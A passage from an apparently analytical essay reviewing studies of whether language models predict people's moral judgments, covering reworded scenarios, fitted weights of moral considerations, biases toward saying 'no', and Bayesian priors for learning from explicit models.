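The correlation of 0.66 between GPT-4's output and people's judgments contradicts Kwon and colleagues' description of GPT-4 on its own as "completely unresponsive" to the morally relevant features. The correlation would have been lower if the output had ignored the number of interested people and the lake's limit.

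A model can be responsive and still score badly on the other two measures. Suppose that 80%, 70%, 30% and 20% of people accept John's action in four versions of the story, and a model predicts 12%, 9%, 5% and 4%. The model predicts the majority view correctly in only two of the four versions, and its average error is 42.5 points, but its predictions correlate with people's judgments at 0.98. GPT-4's predictions may similarly have tended to rise and fall with people's judgments while falling in the wrong part of the scale.

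Correcting the scale would not eliminate the hybrid's lead, though. The squared correlations show that, after the best straight-line adjustment, GPT-4 alone could account for 44% of the variation in people's judgments, the hybrid for 85%, and the formula with people's estimates for 92%. Unlike the gap in mean absolute error on MoralExceptQA, this difference can't be explained by GPT-4's overconfidence alone.

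The main reservation is the size of the test. The original experiment had two lakes and six numbers of interested people. If Kwon and colleagues used the same conditions, they had only 12 cases, and a correlation of 0.66 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.90.

Kwon and colleagues also solved the hardest part of the problem for the hybrid by giving it the universalization formula, which psychologists had developed using these stories and which they knew was the right one to apply. GPT-4 had to infer that the number of other interested people mattered even though none of them would use the hook. Prompting GPT-4 directly to consider what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook would show how much of the hybrid's advantage comes from being given the right question and how much from the formula's arithmetic.

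### Newer language models

These experiments used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Nobody appears to have published scores on the 148 vignettes for any leading model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether hybrids still match or beat direct prompting.

The most recent scores are from 2025, when Chakraborty and colleagues tested 12 open models. When prompted for a verdict without reasoning, the models got between 52.0% and 64.0% of the vignettes right, and nine of them did worse than a model that always answers "no" (60.81%). All 12 improved when prompted to reason from first principles. Llama 3.3 70B improved the most, from 56.1% to 72.3%, and Mistral Large scored highest, at 74.3%.

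This fits the earlier results, in which reasoning steps helped a model that had scored about the same as always giving one answer, and hurt a model that had scored well above that. Even the best of these scores is 10 points below GPT-4's score when it was asked directly. The comparison is approximate, because Chakraborty and colleagues used different prompts and a setting that makes answers more random. Some of the models may also have seen the vignettes in training, but if they did, it helped them little.

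In 2025, Levine and colleagues tested stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, on 130 new cases about Hank and 240 similar cases about AI assistants. Hank can, for example, earn $1 million by replacing a flower in his neighbor's flowerbed with a plastic one, or ten cents by pouring concrete down drains. On the cases about AI assistants, the models gave the expected answer almost every time when the prompt told them to simulate a bargain. When the prompt only asked a yes-or-no question, they did noticeably worse on the cases where breaking the rule would benefit everyone.

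However, the researchers did not survey anyone. They chose the expected answers themselves, based on what ideal bargainers would agree to, so a prompt that tells a model to bargain will naturally do well. In the original study of Hank's case, no sum of money raised people's acceptance much above 60%. If the same is true of the plastic flower, Levine and colleagues would score a model that answers "yes" with certainty as fully correct, even though its estimate of the acceptance share would be too high by about 40 points.

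## Whether language models follow the meaning of reworded cases

People think well of someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. Changing just the word "wrongfully" to "rightfully" turns their average rating negative. A model that predicts moral judgments has to account for such changes, and two groups of researchers have reached different conclusions about whether language models do.

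### Similar text and similar meaning

Sarah Schröder and colleagues argued in August 2025, in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, that language models generalize over similar text rather than similar meaning. Machine learning gives good reasons to expect a model to do well on new data that resemble its training data. Because language models receive all their input as tokens, which are words or parts of words, Schröder and colleagues expect them to respond well to text that looks like their training text. They see no such reason for confidence when a new case resembles an old one only in meaning, or when it looks like an old one but means something else.

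They point to earlier failures that fit this view. Older language models treated "good" and "bad" as very similar. Some later models did well on standard tests of reasoning about what other people believe, but gave absurd answers when the containers in a story were changed to transparent ones.

The argument shows that failures of the kind Schröder and colleagues describe are possible, but only experiments can show how common they are. Training on text doesn't determine which texts a model will treat as similar, because predicting the next word often requires distinguishing sentences that share nearly all their words. Delphi, for example, gave opposite verdicts on killing a bear to save a child and killing a bear to please a child.

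### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the 464 scenarios that GPT-3.5 had rated in 2023. They changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that its meaning changed. Each of 374 US participants rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The language models received the same instructions and some examples with ratings. The instructions warned that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors.

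The following table shows the average ratings for four of the scenarios, before and after the change.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner → key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
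| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbor → mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's ratings much further than the models'.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average shift in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
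| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

High correlations were easy to get on the original scenarios because people's average ratings were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A predictor that gave one score to every good action and another to every bad one would also have correlated with their ratings at 0.99. The rewording moved many of the averages toward the middle of the scale, where giving only two scores no longer works, so part of the fall in correlation is due to the test being harder.

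GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error, calculated from the published averages, also rose from 0.89 points on the original scenarios to 2.78 on the reworded ones. Using people's ratings of the originals to predict their ratings of the reworded versions would have given a correlation of 0.54. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better than that. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, but with 30 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

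Centaur did about as well as Llama, so its fine-tuning on psychological experiments made little difference here. The models' ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.92, which is higher than any model's correlation with people, so agreement among the models was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

### Seventy-two clearer scenarios

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, object that many of the reworded scenarios barely make sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." For their own study, they wrote new versions of 72 published scenarios, varying how much the action helped or harmed someone, how vulnerable that person was, and whether the agent acted intentionally. They recruited 727 people, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the scenarios.

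The next table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings and its mean squared error. Squaring each error before averaging gives large errors more weight.

| Model | Correlation, published | Correlation, new | Squared error, published | Squared error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
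| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Averaged over the models, the absolute error was 0.08 points higher on the reworded scenarios than on the originals (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20). This is good evidence that the models handled these rewordings about as well as the originals.

The models were still less accurate than a second group of people would have been. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split the human ratings of each scenario at random into two halves, the halves' averages differed by 0.23 points. That difference was statistically significant every time, so they reasonably warn against reading much into the models' errors also being significant. But even the best model, Qwen, had a typical error of 0.78 points on the new scenarios (the square root of its squared error), roughly three times the difference between the two halves.

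Dillion and colleagues don't report how much their rewordings changed people's ratings. If most of the changes were small, a model could have done well even if the new words barely affected its ratings. To know how hard the test was, we would need the score of a predictor that repeats the original ratings, as with the 0.54 above.

### Why the two studies disagree

Newer models don't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Only Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-5, but both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people was 0.53 on one set of reworded scenarios and 0.94 on the other.

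The prompts also differed. Schröder and colleagues gave the models example ratings and a warning about strange content, whereas Dillion and colleagues gave neither. Such choices can matter, since *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites work in which seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt's format greatly changed the output.

Dillion and colleagues also tested their four models on Schröder and colleagues' 30 pairs. The average error was 1.08 points higher on the reworded versions than on the originals, compared with 0.08 points higher for Dillion and colleagues' own pairs. Since the models were the same for both sets, the scenarios must account for most of the difference between the two studies. Newer models and different prompts may still have helped somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini's error rose by 1.89 points in Schröder and colleagues' original experiment.

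Participants rated Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios as more confusing (2.70 on average) than Dillion and colleagues' new scenarios (1.58) or the originals of both sets (about 1.45). They also disagreed more about how to judge the reworded versions. Both confusion and disagreement predicted larger errors by the models.

Dillion and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the error would have risen if the rewording had not made the scenarios more confusing. This adjustment reduced the estimated rise from 1.08 points to 0.63, which was still statistically significant. When they also adjusted for disagreement, the rise fell to 0.44 and was no longer significant. They conclude that unstable human judgments of confusing items probably caused a large part of the poor performance.

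This conclusion is stronger than the regression supports. With only thirty pairs, the confidence interval for the last estimate runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with both no remaining gap and one as large as the original.

Adjusting for disagreement is also questionable, because people can disagree about a clear case. Of the 30 reworded scenarios, Schröder and colleagues' participants disagreed most about the one on rightfully convicted prisoners, and second most about one in which someone runs on the course during a marathon in order to win. (In the original, the person takes a shortcut.) GPT-4o-mini made its two largest errors on these scenarios, missing people's average by more than 5 points on both. It rated running the marathon −3.90, almost the most unethical rating possible, whereas people rated it 1.22. Adjusting for disagreement partly discounts these errors, although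 both sentences are easy to understand. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of disagreement mixes sampling noise with genuine controversy.

Sampling noise can't explain much of GPT-4o-mini's average error of 2.78 points. About 187 people rated each version in the original experiment, so the averages would typically be off by only about 0.13 points.

### Whether strange cases are a fair test

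There is good reason to leave out the case of the kitten and the tree. Some readers may assume that two words were swapped by accident, in which case the average rating combines judgments of different events. Correcting an apparent slip like this is usually helpful in everyday conversation, and a model that does so has arguably understood the writer better than one that takes the sentence literally. In this experiment, however, the instructions explicitly ruled out such corrections.

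A test of novelty can't exclude everything that sounds strange. Levine and colleagues made their fantastical stories strange on purpose, and many real developments seemed bizarre before they became familiar. A predictor doesn't need to know what a sentence means to predict how people will react to it. One scenario describes a man who blocked his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. People gave it an average rating of −0.06, close to neutral, while GPT-4o-mini gave it −3.67, nearly the same as for a man who blocks his wife from leaving home. Even a reader who found the sentence baffling could have guessed that people would judge it less harshly than the case about leaving home.

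Strange cases are therefore a fair test of how well a model predicts people's answers to arbitrary sentences, but they are a poor guide to how it will do on a new moral problem, because an incoherent sentence doesn't pose a moral problem. Coherent situations that nobody has written about before matter most for this purpose. Neither set of scenarios contains many of these, since both groups started from published scenarios.

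### Errors on sensible cases

Language models can miss a change in meaning even when the wording is clear. An announcement from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, describes a 2025 study in which Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered well-known cases in medical ethics. In one such case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. When the case was changed so that the parents had already consented, many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Confusing wording can't explain this error, because the altered case is clear. However, the announcement doesn't give the number of models that made it, and the study concerned sound medical advice rather than the prediction of people's judgments.

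Newer models still seem to be influenced by a question's familiar form, though the evidence comes from riddles rather than moral cases. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles with questions that sound like riddles but have literal answers. Nine recent models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the imitations, where they tended to look for a clever answer that wasn't needed. The models that could recall more of the riddles almost word for word also solved more of them, which suggests they were partly relying on memory.

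The opposite failure is to change a verdict when only the wording has changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested for this with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault before and after another model edited the posts. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, because the models gave a different verdict on 4 to 13% of posts when asked the same question again.

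Retelling a post from a different point of view, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of the models' verdicts. These changes may not be errors, even though the conflict was the same. A story told by one of the people involved invites sympathy or suspicion, so readers might also change their minds when they hear it from an outsider. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't collect human ratings of the retold posts, so we don't know whether the models became worse at predicting people's judgments.

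### Cases that are sensible and new

A better test would use situations that are easy to understand but have no close precedent, such as the one with the invented rule against cannonballing into a pool. Children, pools and paintings are familiar, but few people had considered whether someone may splash when rain has already ruined the art. Researchers would have to keep new cases like this offline until they had tested the models.

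They would also have to check that the cases are clear. Two reviewers inspected 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edited posts, and 94% passed every check for coherence and unintended changes. Language models could help with this step. In Dillion and colleagues' study, GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's actual ratings, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. But the final choice of cases shouldn't be left to the model being tested, because it might discard the ones it misinterprets.

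Each new case should come in several versions. Some should change the wording in ways that reverse people's judgment, which would catch models that ignore new wording. Others should change just as many words without affecting people's judgment, which would catch models that overreact. The main score should be how closely the model's shifts in judgment match people's, reported alongside its absolute error, because correlations can hide large errors, as they did in the study described by Ohio State University.

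New answers from people are useful for testing models even when the questions are old. Dillion and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B with a 32-country survey about family and gender roles, published after both models' training data end. Across countries and questions, the correlation between predicted and actual average answers was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama, much lower than the 0.95 for short moral scenarios rated by Americans. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the high correlation on those scenarios clearly doesn't carry over to every kind of moral question.

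Neither group ran an explicit model or a hybrid on its scenarios, and nobody else appears to have. The formulas for Hank's case, the lake and the line would not apply to most of these scenarios. But Dillion and colleagues varied help, harm, vulnerability and intention, the kinds of features an explicit model needs. Researchers could have people rate these features, fit a simple formula to the published scenarios, and test whether the formula predicts judgments of the new ones as well as GPT-5 does.

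A hybrid would still depend on a language model to detect the word "rightfully". If the model recorded the prisoners as innocent, the formula would produce the wrong judgment. Asking GPT-4o-mini whether the prisoners in the sentence were guilty would help show whether it had misread the word.

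## Whether matching verdicts come from weighing the same considerations

A language model can interpret every word of a case correctly and still mispredict how people will react, because it weighs the facts differently than they do. This difference may never show up in its predictions about familiar cases.

Suppose that judgments about cutting in line depend on two features: how badly the person needs something and how long the others will have to wait. Each runs from −4 to 4, with 0 for an ordinary customer. People's acceptance share, in percent, is 50 + 8 × need − 2 × delay, while a language model predicts 50 + 2 × need − 8 × delay. (Both formulas are invented.)

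| Customer | Need | Delay | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic, wants a bottle of juice | 4 | −4 | 90% | 90% |
| Hungry, wants a sandwich | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Bored, wants twenty sandwiches | −4 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Diabetic, wants juice and twenty sandwiches | 4 | 4 | 74% | 26% |
| Bored, wants a napkin | −4 | −4 | 26% | 74% |

In the first three cases, need rises as delay falls, and the language model's predictions are perfect. The last two cases break that pattern, and the model misses by 48 points on each. No measure of success could have revealed the problem from the first three cases alone. Those cases also can't show how people weigh need and delay, since any two weights that add up to 10 fit them perfectly. A researcher who fitted an explicit model to them could make the same mistake as the language model.

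### Estimating weights from verdicts

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare the weights themselves. They collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Most were about causation, but 62, from four of the papers, were moral dilemmas. They gathered 25 yes-or-no answers to each story, and two experts marked which of five moral factors it contained. The factors included whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent used personal force, such as pushing someone.

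The weight of a factor is then a difference between two averages:

weight = (average share of "yes" in stories with the factor) − (average share of "yes" in stories without it)

If people accept 60% of actions whose harm was inevitable and 45% of those whose harm was avoidable, inevitability has a weight of 15 percentage points.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than any other model did, though only on 41.9% of the moral stories when the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". The weights showed that people were more willing to accept a harmful action when the agent's own life was also at stake, whereas GPT-4 was less willing. GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to accept harm done by personal force, but neither it nor any other model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means. Misreading does not seem to be the cause, since GPT-4 got the facts right in all ten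 cases when Nie and colleagues had it explain ten of its mistaken verdicts on the moral stories.

These models are now outdated, and the estimates were rough even when the models were current. Researchers wrote the 62 stories for their own earlier experiments, so the factors don't occur in balanced combinations. If most of the stories about pushing also use the victim as a means, the difference in averages for each factor includes some of the other's effect.

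In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by generating stories from a causal diagram with three binary variables: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or inevitable, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 scenarios, each with eight versions, for a total of 400 stories.

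In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park, which will close it to residents for a while. In one version, they would keep the park if she did nothing. In another, a city mandate would close it anyway. In a third, a colleague is renovating the park and Noor doesn't stop her. Every setting of each factor appears equally often with every setting of the other two, so their effects can be separated, unlike those of need and delay.

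In one study, 100 people rated versions of ten scenarios with mild harms. They found avoidable harm less permissible than inevitable harm (an estimated difference of 0.24) and harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect (0.09). GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed both effects, so GPT-4 was sensitive to a distinction it had seemed to ignore in MoCa. The effect may have appeared here because the balanced design made small effects easier to detect.

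The method has a weakness when a language model writes its own test. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when generating the stories, so the researchers had to supervise that step. Without supervision, the stories would have mixed up the two, which is the error the test was meant to detect.

### What moves people and what moves models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how context changes moral judgments, using a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice. It contains 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, each with up to three variations. One spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, one vividly describes the suffering this would relieve, and one replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. For example, someone who would never smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their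 own child. Sauter and Schirmer measured the shift, which is how much a variation raises the probability of choosing to break the rule.

Most of the 22 models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points. On average, the models moved most when the variation spelled out the consequences and least when it changed the relationship. The 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas showed the opposite order, moving 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for consequences.

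This reversal is uncertain. Each person saw one version of each dilemma, so each version presumably got about 33 answers. By a rough calculation, the 3.9-point gap between people's largest and smallest shifts is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that a model that agrees with people on the original dilemmas doesn't necessarily agree with them on the shifts. They give figures for the best-aligned model from each of six providers. The last three columns contain rank correlations between each model's shifts and people's.

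| Model | Agreement on originals | Consequences | Suffering | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Across the six models, agreement on the originals correlates at 0.07 with the average of the other three columns. The correlation rises to 0.73 without OpenHermes, a small model with the lowest agreement and the highest average. Six models are too few to settle the question either way.

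The human data are also noisy. With 33 answers per version, the measured shift for a single dilemma would typically be off by about 10 points, roughly the size of the average shift. Even a model that weighed considerations exactly as the population does would correlate only modestly with the measured shifts. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge the lack of variations that change something irrelevant, so some of each shift could be a reaction to extra text.

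How much weight a model gives to relationships may depend on what the researcher asks. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presented six models with cases in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. The models nearly always answered "yes" when asked whether reporting the crime is right, and closeness made little difference. When asked whether people actually report it, their "yes" answers fell sharply as the relationship became closer.

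The models had apparently learned that loyalty affects what people do, but gave it little weight in their own verdicts. Asking a model what people would say might therefore yield better predictions than asking for its own judgment. The study doesn't establish this, because people may fail to report a brother and still think they should have.

### The same verdict with different motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares what people and models assume about the person they are judging. In the scenario, a physician either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742, and five models rated the physician's character and possible motives on a six-point scale. The table shows how the ratings changed when the physician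 reported the fraud, with the human ratings taken from the smaller group.

| Rater | Moral character | Wish to help others | Hostility to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

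DeepSeek-V3's change in character ratings was within 0.11 points of people's. But the model inferred more kindness from the report, while people inferred no more kindness than before and somewhat more hostility. Rescaling the character ratings would neither reveal nor remove this difference.

The models differed from people both in their hostility ratings and in how much their character ratings changed with hostility. Among people, each additional point of hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most of the models, the change was between −0.07 and +0.01. If a new version of the story revealed that the physician had a grudge against the colleague, people would presumably rate the report much lower than the models would, though nobody has tested this.

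Wu and Dreher interpret the coefficients cautiously. Participants and models rated motives and character together, so they may not have judged the motive first. The models also gave the highest possible rating very often, which can obscure a relationship between the ratings.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Models and people sometimes differ over features that people barely notice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People often prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, and the models had this preference more strongly than people did in dilemmas that set harms and benefits against a moral rule. In two more studies, most models also favored the answer "no" regardless of what it meant.

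404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", and answering "no" to both is inconsistent. Rewording questions in this way changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the language models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

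Another result follows the same pattern as the example about lines. When helping others required action, such as quitting a job, people and models both chose to help about half the time. When helping only required carrying on as before, people still chose to help about half the time, but the models did so 99.25% of the time. Testing only the first kind of question would have made the models look as altruistic as people.

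The preference for "no" may have affected the scores on MoralExceptQA. Answering "no" there always means keeping the rule, so a model that favors "no" will look strict about rules, and GPT-4 was too strict in almost all of its errors. This is only a conjecture, because Cheung and colleagues tested later versions of GPT-4. Researchers could check it by reversing half the questions, for example by asking whether it would be wrong for the child to jump into the pool.

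The training that turns a language model into a chatbot seems to cause these biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The version without chatbot training did not, and neither did Centaur, the version fine-tuned on psychological experiments. Training a model to give good advice may therefore make it worse at predicting ordinary people's choices.

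### Adding up good and bad acts

A formula that adds up weighted features assumes that the parts of a case determine the judgment of the whole. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for language models. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better. At first, each person was described by one act from a list of 229. The researchers used these choices to rate the acts with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. The models then compared people described by two acts each, in 160 combinations.

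Across 29,134 choices, the sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of their combinations. This figure measures how well each model's verdicts on single acts predict its own verdicts on combinations, not how well the models predict people's verdicts. Some of the other 27% is probably noise, since each combination appeared in only about 15 comparisons per model.

But all ten models also departed from addition in the same way. A person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong, such as someone who rescued a stranger from a fire but punched a friend in an argument, scored on average 35 points higher than a person with two minor virtues, although the sums were almost equal. The effect is small, since a 35-point lead on the usual chess scale means winning about 55% of the time.

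Zhang and colleagues also asked 25 people to judge ten of the comparisons. When one person in the comparison had clearly done better things, 91.2% of the answers matched the models' ranking. On the five comparisons designed to detect the premium for extreme acts, only 62.4% matched, although all ten models gave the same ranking on each of the five.

This contrast exaggerates the difference between people and models. A model's rating combines many choices, while each participant gave a single vote, and a majority of participants agreed with the models on all five comparisons. People may well have the same premium. Predicting acceptance shares would still require knowing that participants were closely divided, which the models' unanimous rankings do not show.

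### Whether higher stakes change the reasoning

People may also change how they reason from one case to the next. Resource-rational contractualism, the theory that people follow rules to save effort unless a better answer is worth the extra effort, implies that they rely less on rules when more is at stake. In 2024, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this with 200 people and three language models in *Resource-rational moral judgment*.

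In one scenario, a doctor has ten patients waiting, and the first in line is not the sickest. The symptoms are mild to moderate at low stakes and moderate to severe at high stakes, but the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest stays the same. In the other scenario, a stranger offers Hank $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbors' front doors blue. The table shows average ratings at low and then high stakes, on a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

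| Action | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats the first patient in line | 5.6 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 6.5 |
| Doctor treats someone else first | 4.2 → 5.4 | 3.4 → 4.8 |
| Hank turns the stranger away | 6.4 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 7.0 |
| Hank accepts | 4.4 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 3.8 |

Three of GPT-4's four ratings moved in the same direction as people's. But when asked whom the doctor should treat first, GPT-4 always chose the first patient in line, whereas more people chose a sicker patient as the stakes rose. When Hank was offered $5 million, many people thought he should give about half to his neighbors, while GPT-4 mostly suggested a small share that would roughly cover the damage. GPT-3.5's ratings did not change significantly, and Mixtral's changed as predicted only for Hank accepting the offer.

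The evidence that people reasoned more at high stakes is indirect, because the researchers measured neither time nor effort. The 2018 formula for Hank's case also predicts higher acceptance for a larger offer, even if people don't change how they decide. The even splits are better evidence, since someone only compensating the neighbors for the damage would not suggest them. GPT-4 showed no sign of extra reasoning. It gave each rating as a single number, so the shift could just mean that its verdicts depend on the severity of the symptoms and the size of the offer.

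### What fitted weights leave open

These studies use explicit models to measure how much each consideration counts in a verdict. A simple formula reduces hundreds of verdicts to a few weights, much as COMETH learned weights for features of its scenarios, and researchers can then compare the weights of people and machines. The formula can also come from outside research on moral judgment. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of how people balance competing aims in polite speech. They found that the balance in language models shifted most early in post-training, and that the choice of starting model had a lasting effect.

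Some researchers reduce the comparison to a single number. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates nine weights for each model from thousands of dilemmas about self-driving cars, such as the weight of sparing the young or sparing more people. It then computes the Euclidean distance between the model's weights and people's. This makes models easy to rank, but two models at the same distance can differ from people in entirely different ways.

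It isn't clear that newer models are getting closer to the weights people give different considerations. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more capable models differ more from the average answers of US adults, although its author calls the results preliminary because the samples were small.

How a researcher presents the options can also distort the weights. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to trivial changes such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold up. Sauter and Schirmer guarded against this by averaging over three forms of the question and both orders of the answers.

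Even accurate weights only describe behavior. In the example about lines, people might arrive at 74% by adding up need and delay, by imagining what the customers would agree to, or by remembering similar cases, and the same formula would fit all three. The difference hardly matters for predicting new cases within the range used to estimate the weights, but outside that range the three procedures could give different answers.

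Asking a model for its considerations does not settle the matter either, because the considerations it lists are a poor guide to what changes its verdict. Zhu and Lazar chose cases in which philosophers raised many points that the models missed. When they compared the philosophers' scoring guides with the models', the points that only the philosophers had included were more often about consequences. Yet consequences had the largest effect on the verdicts of most of Sauter and Schirmer's models.

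Better evidence about how a model reaches its verdicts has to come from inside the model. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it read each dilemma and its variation, and averaged the differences between the two. They then added multiples of this average to the model's activity, or subtracted them, on dilemmas they had held back. Adding made the verdicts shift more in response to the variations, and subtracting canceled or even reversed the shifts, while scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points. Part of this small model's internal activity therefore controls how strongly the context affects its verdict, which a formula fitted to the verdicts could not have shown. How the model combines the context with the rule against the action is still unknown.

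## Explicit models as a starting point for learning

Hybrid models apply a formula to each new case. A researcher can also use the formula earlier, to give a learning system a prior, which is a set of expectations that the system then revises using human data. The prior matters most when data are scarce, as they always are for a rule that nobody has studied.

### Three forms of prior

The simplest form is a probability distribution over the weights of features. Suppose that studies of lines suggest that each step of need adds 8 points to the acceptance share, and a researcher now turns to the ban on cannonballs. She expects need to count about as much at the pool, give or take 2 points. She then tests three pairs of pool vignettes that differ by one step of need. The shares differ by 2, 4 and 3 points, and with about 300 people per vignette, each difference would typically be off by about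 4 points. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the observations, dividing each by the square of its uncertainty:

w = (8/2² + 2/4² + 4/4² + 3/4²) / (1/2² + 3/4²) = 5.9

The result depends on how firmly she held her expectation and how much data she collected. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Prior for the weight of need | Pairs of vignettes, averaging 3 points | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.0 |
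| 8, give or take 2 | 3 | 5.9 |
| 8, give or take 8 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 8, give or take 2 | 30 | 3.6 |

The narrow prior has improved her estimate if the three low results were due to chance, but has made it worse if need really does count for less at the pool.

A prior can also take the form of a penalty. Training a model usually means adjusting it until its errors are as small as possible, and the researcher can add a charge for departing from the explicit model's predictions:

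total = Σ (observed share − q)² + μ × Σ (explicit model's share − q)²

Here q is the learner's prediction, and μ sets the penalty for departing from the explicit model's prediction. If 40% of people accept an action, the explicit model predicts 70%, and μ is 0.5, the best q for that case is 50%. The second sum can include cases that nobody has judged, so the explicit model can guide the learner where there are no human data.

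A penalty on weights is equivalent to the first form of prior. In the pool example, the w that minimizes (2 − w)²/4² + (4 − w)²/4² + (3 − w)²/4² + (w − 8)²/2² is again 5.9.

In pretraining, researchers use the explicit model to generate judgments of many invented cases and train a neural network to reproduce them. They then continue training the network on a smaller set of human judgments. The network starts out close to the explicit model, but nothing in the later training keeps it close.

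### Eight choices and eighteen weights

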